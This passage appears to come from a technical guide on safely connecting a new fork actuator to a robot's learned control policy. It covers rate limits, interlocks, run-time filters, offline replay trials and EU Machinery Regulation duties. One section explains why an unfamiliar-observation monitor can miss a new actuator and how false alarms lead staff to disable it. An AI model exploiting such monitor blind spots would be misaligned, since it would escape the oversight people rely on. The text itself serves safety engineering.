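If the policy's weights can't be changed, the simplest measure is to hold the fork at a neutral command and give the policy no access to it. The robot then never lifts on its own, but the fork still makes it heavier and longer, so the engineers have to test its driving again. An emergency brake protects people only if something applies it, so holding it at neutral would be useless. It would need a separate controller, such as a circuit that stops the wheels when a sensor detects an obstacle.

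If the policy does get access, the engineers can limit what its commands do. A speed limit, for example, gives people time to react. If a worker needs three seconds to press the stop button, a fork rising at five centimetres per second moves 15 centimetres in that time, while one rising at 50 centimetres per second moves 150 centimetres.

A speed limit doesn't restrict how far the fork can move, though, so the fork also needs a maximum height. Similarly, a software agent that may delete ten files an hour can delete 240 in a day. Moving deleted files to a recoverable folder may protect the company better than the hourly limit.

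Engineers can also add an *interlock*, which permits a command only under certain conditions. For example, the fork might work only when the wheels are still and a sensor detects nothing overhead. This is probably the best protection against lifting under a shelf, but it depends on the sensor. Dirt can make the sensor miss a shelf, which lets the robot lift under it, or detect an obstacle that isn't there, which stops the robot from lifting at all. Wrongly blocking a command is usually the safer fault for a fork, but it is the more dangerous fault for an actuator that people rely on in an emergency, as with the Airbus in Warsaw.

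Limits on a new actuator can make it worse in other ways. A robot that drives at two metres per second and brakes at two metres per second squared stops within one metre. If the engineers halve the braking force to protect the robot's load, it needs two metres to stop.

A *run-time filter* is more flexible than a fixed limit because it checks each command as the policy gives it and replaces the unsafe ones. It needs rules or predictions for each actuator it checks. A filter built for the wheels can prevent collisions, but it can't detect an unsafe lift until engineers extend it to the fork.

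### A trial on recorded states

Before connecting the fork, the engineers can find out how often the policy would use it. They record the robot's observations during a normal day, feed them to the enlarged network and note the probability of "lift" at each step.

Suppose the robot takes 10,000 steps a day and spends 100 of them under loaded shelves. In the open aisles its logits are 5, 2, 1 and 0. Under the shelves it has less reason to prefer one direction, and they are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of lifts for two choices of starting weights:

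| Where the robot is | Steps | Lifts if the new weights are zeros | Lifts if they are the average of the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisles | 9,900 | 62 | 438 |
| Under loaded shelves | 100 | 8 | 13 |

With zeros, the robot would lift on only 0.7% of all steps but on 8% of the steps under shelves, or about eight times a day. The engineers should therefore count lifts separately for the places where a lift could do harm.

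Adding up the probabilities that the policy gives "lift" works better than watching which actions it chooses. If "lift" has a one-in-a-million chance in some recorded state, the engineers can see that number, but a live test would almost certainly miss it. For a greedy policy, they count the states in which "lift" has the highest score. For a motor on a continuous channel, they check how large the commands are and how often those commands would push it past a safe speed.

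The recordings contain no state in which the fork is up, so the trial can predict the first lift of a trip but not what happens afterwards. To cover some states with the fork up, technicians could set it to several heights by hand, drive the robot around an empty hall and run the trial again on the new recordings. A policy with memory needs more care, because its hidden state during a replay reflects a trip without any lifts. The trial also can't cover unusual situations that didn't occur on the recorded days, so the company still needs the limits.

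### Why an alarm for unfamiliar observations can stay silent

Some systems have a detector that compares each observation with those from training and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Such a detector can miss a new actuator because it computes its score from the observation alone. If the robot's camera points forwards and no sensor measures the fork, the robot gets the same observation at the same place in the aisle whether or not the fork is connected. The detector then gives the same score in both cases, however sensitive it is.

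The alarm can go off only after the fork has changed something the sensors measure, which may be when a pallet falls in front of the camera. Similarly, an administrator can give a software agent permission to delete files without changing anything the agent observes, and the first sign of the new permission may be a missing file.

If the tips of a harmless fork appear at the bottom of every camera image, the detector may raise false alarms all day, and staff may switch the detector off.

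One alternative is to predict the next observation from the current one and the robot's command, then compare the prediction with what happens. This can reveal, for example, that "north" now moves the robot more slowly, but only after the robot has acted. A simpler method is to keep a list of the actuators from training and compare it with what is connected now. Stable-Baselines3 does part of this by raising an error when a loaded policy's action set differs from that of its environment. This check can't detect a second actuator wired to an output that the policy already had, so somebody also has to check the wiring.

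### When a changed machine counts as a new one

In the European Union, a company that fits a fork to a robot may soon take on the legal duties of the robot's manufacturer under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive without a transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an overview by the law firm Gowling WLG. Some pages still give the date as 14 January, which was a mistake in the original text. The mistake was corrected in July 2023, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a list kept by the safety-software company IBF Solutions.

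The duties apply if the change is a *substantial modification*. It has to meet four conditions:

- Someone makes the change, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

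Adding a fork that could tip the robot over would probably qualify if the robot needs a counterweight. Adding a fork that needs an overhead scanner would probably qualify too, if the engineers have to modify the safety control system to use the scanner. Adding a fork that the manufacturer had planned as an accessory would not qualify. Connecting a policy to a fork already on the robot could also qualify, because a modification can be made by "digital means".

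None of the conditions depends on whether the controller can use the new part competently, so a company couldn't avoid these duties by arguing that its policy hasn't learned to lift.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine has to prepare technical documentation, assess whether the machine meets the safety requirements, declare on their sole responsibility that it does, and keep the documents for at least ten years. People who modify their own machines for non-professional use are exempt. The fork may count as *interchangeable equipment*, a device that an operator attaches to a machine already in service to give it a new function. The regulation covers such equipment as a separate product, so the fork's manufacturer may have duties too.

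For most machines, the company can do the assessment itself, but some categories require an independent body. According to Gowling WLG, two of these categories cover safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and the firm concludes that any machine learning used for a safety function needs outside certification. That conclusion may be too broad, because a frozen policy doesn't evolve during use. The question matters more for an emergency brake, which clearly has a safety function, than for a fork.

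The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended these rules with effect from 27 July 2026. It exempted machinery from most of the direct requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The definition of a substantial modification stays the same.

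Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change for leaving workers without AI-specific protection for two years. Its example is a hypothetical forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, with no record of why. But the delay doesn't put machinery far behind other products, because the same amendment also postpones the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The rules the Commission writes will probably matter more than the delay. EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks, also says the effect will depend on their content.

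Under another part of the amendment, if somebody substantially modifies a high-risk AI system and becomes legally responsible for it, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. This would have helped the engineers with the fork, but it presumably doesn't apply to the robot's supplier because machinery now falls outside most of the AI Act. The company should therefore ask in its purchase contract for the training records, which show how training treated any unused outputs.
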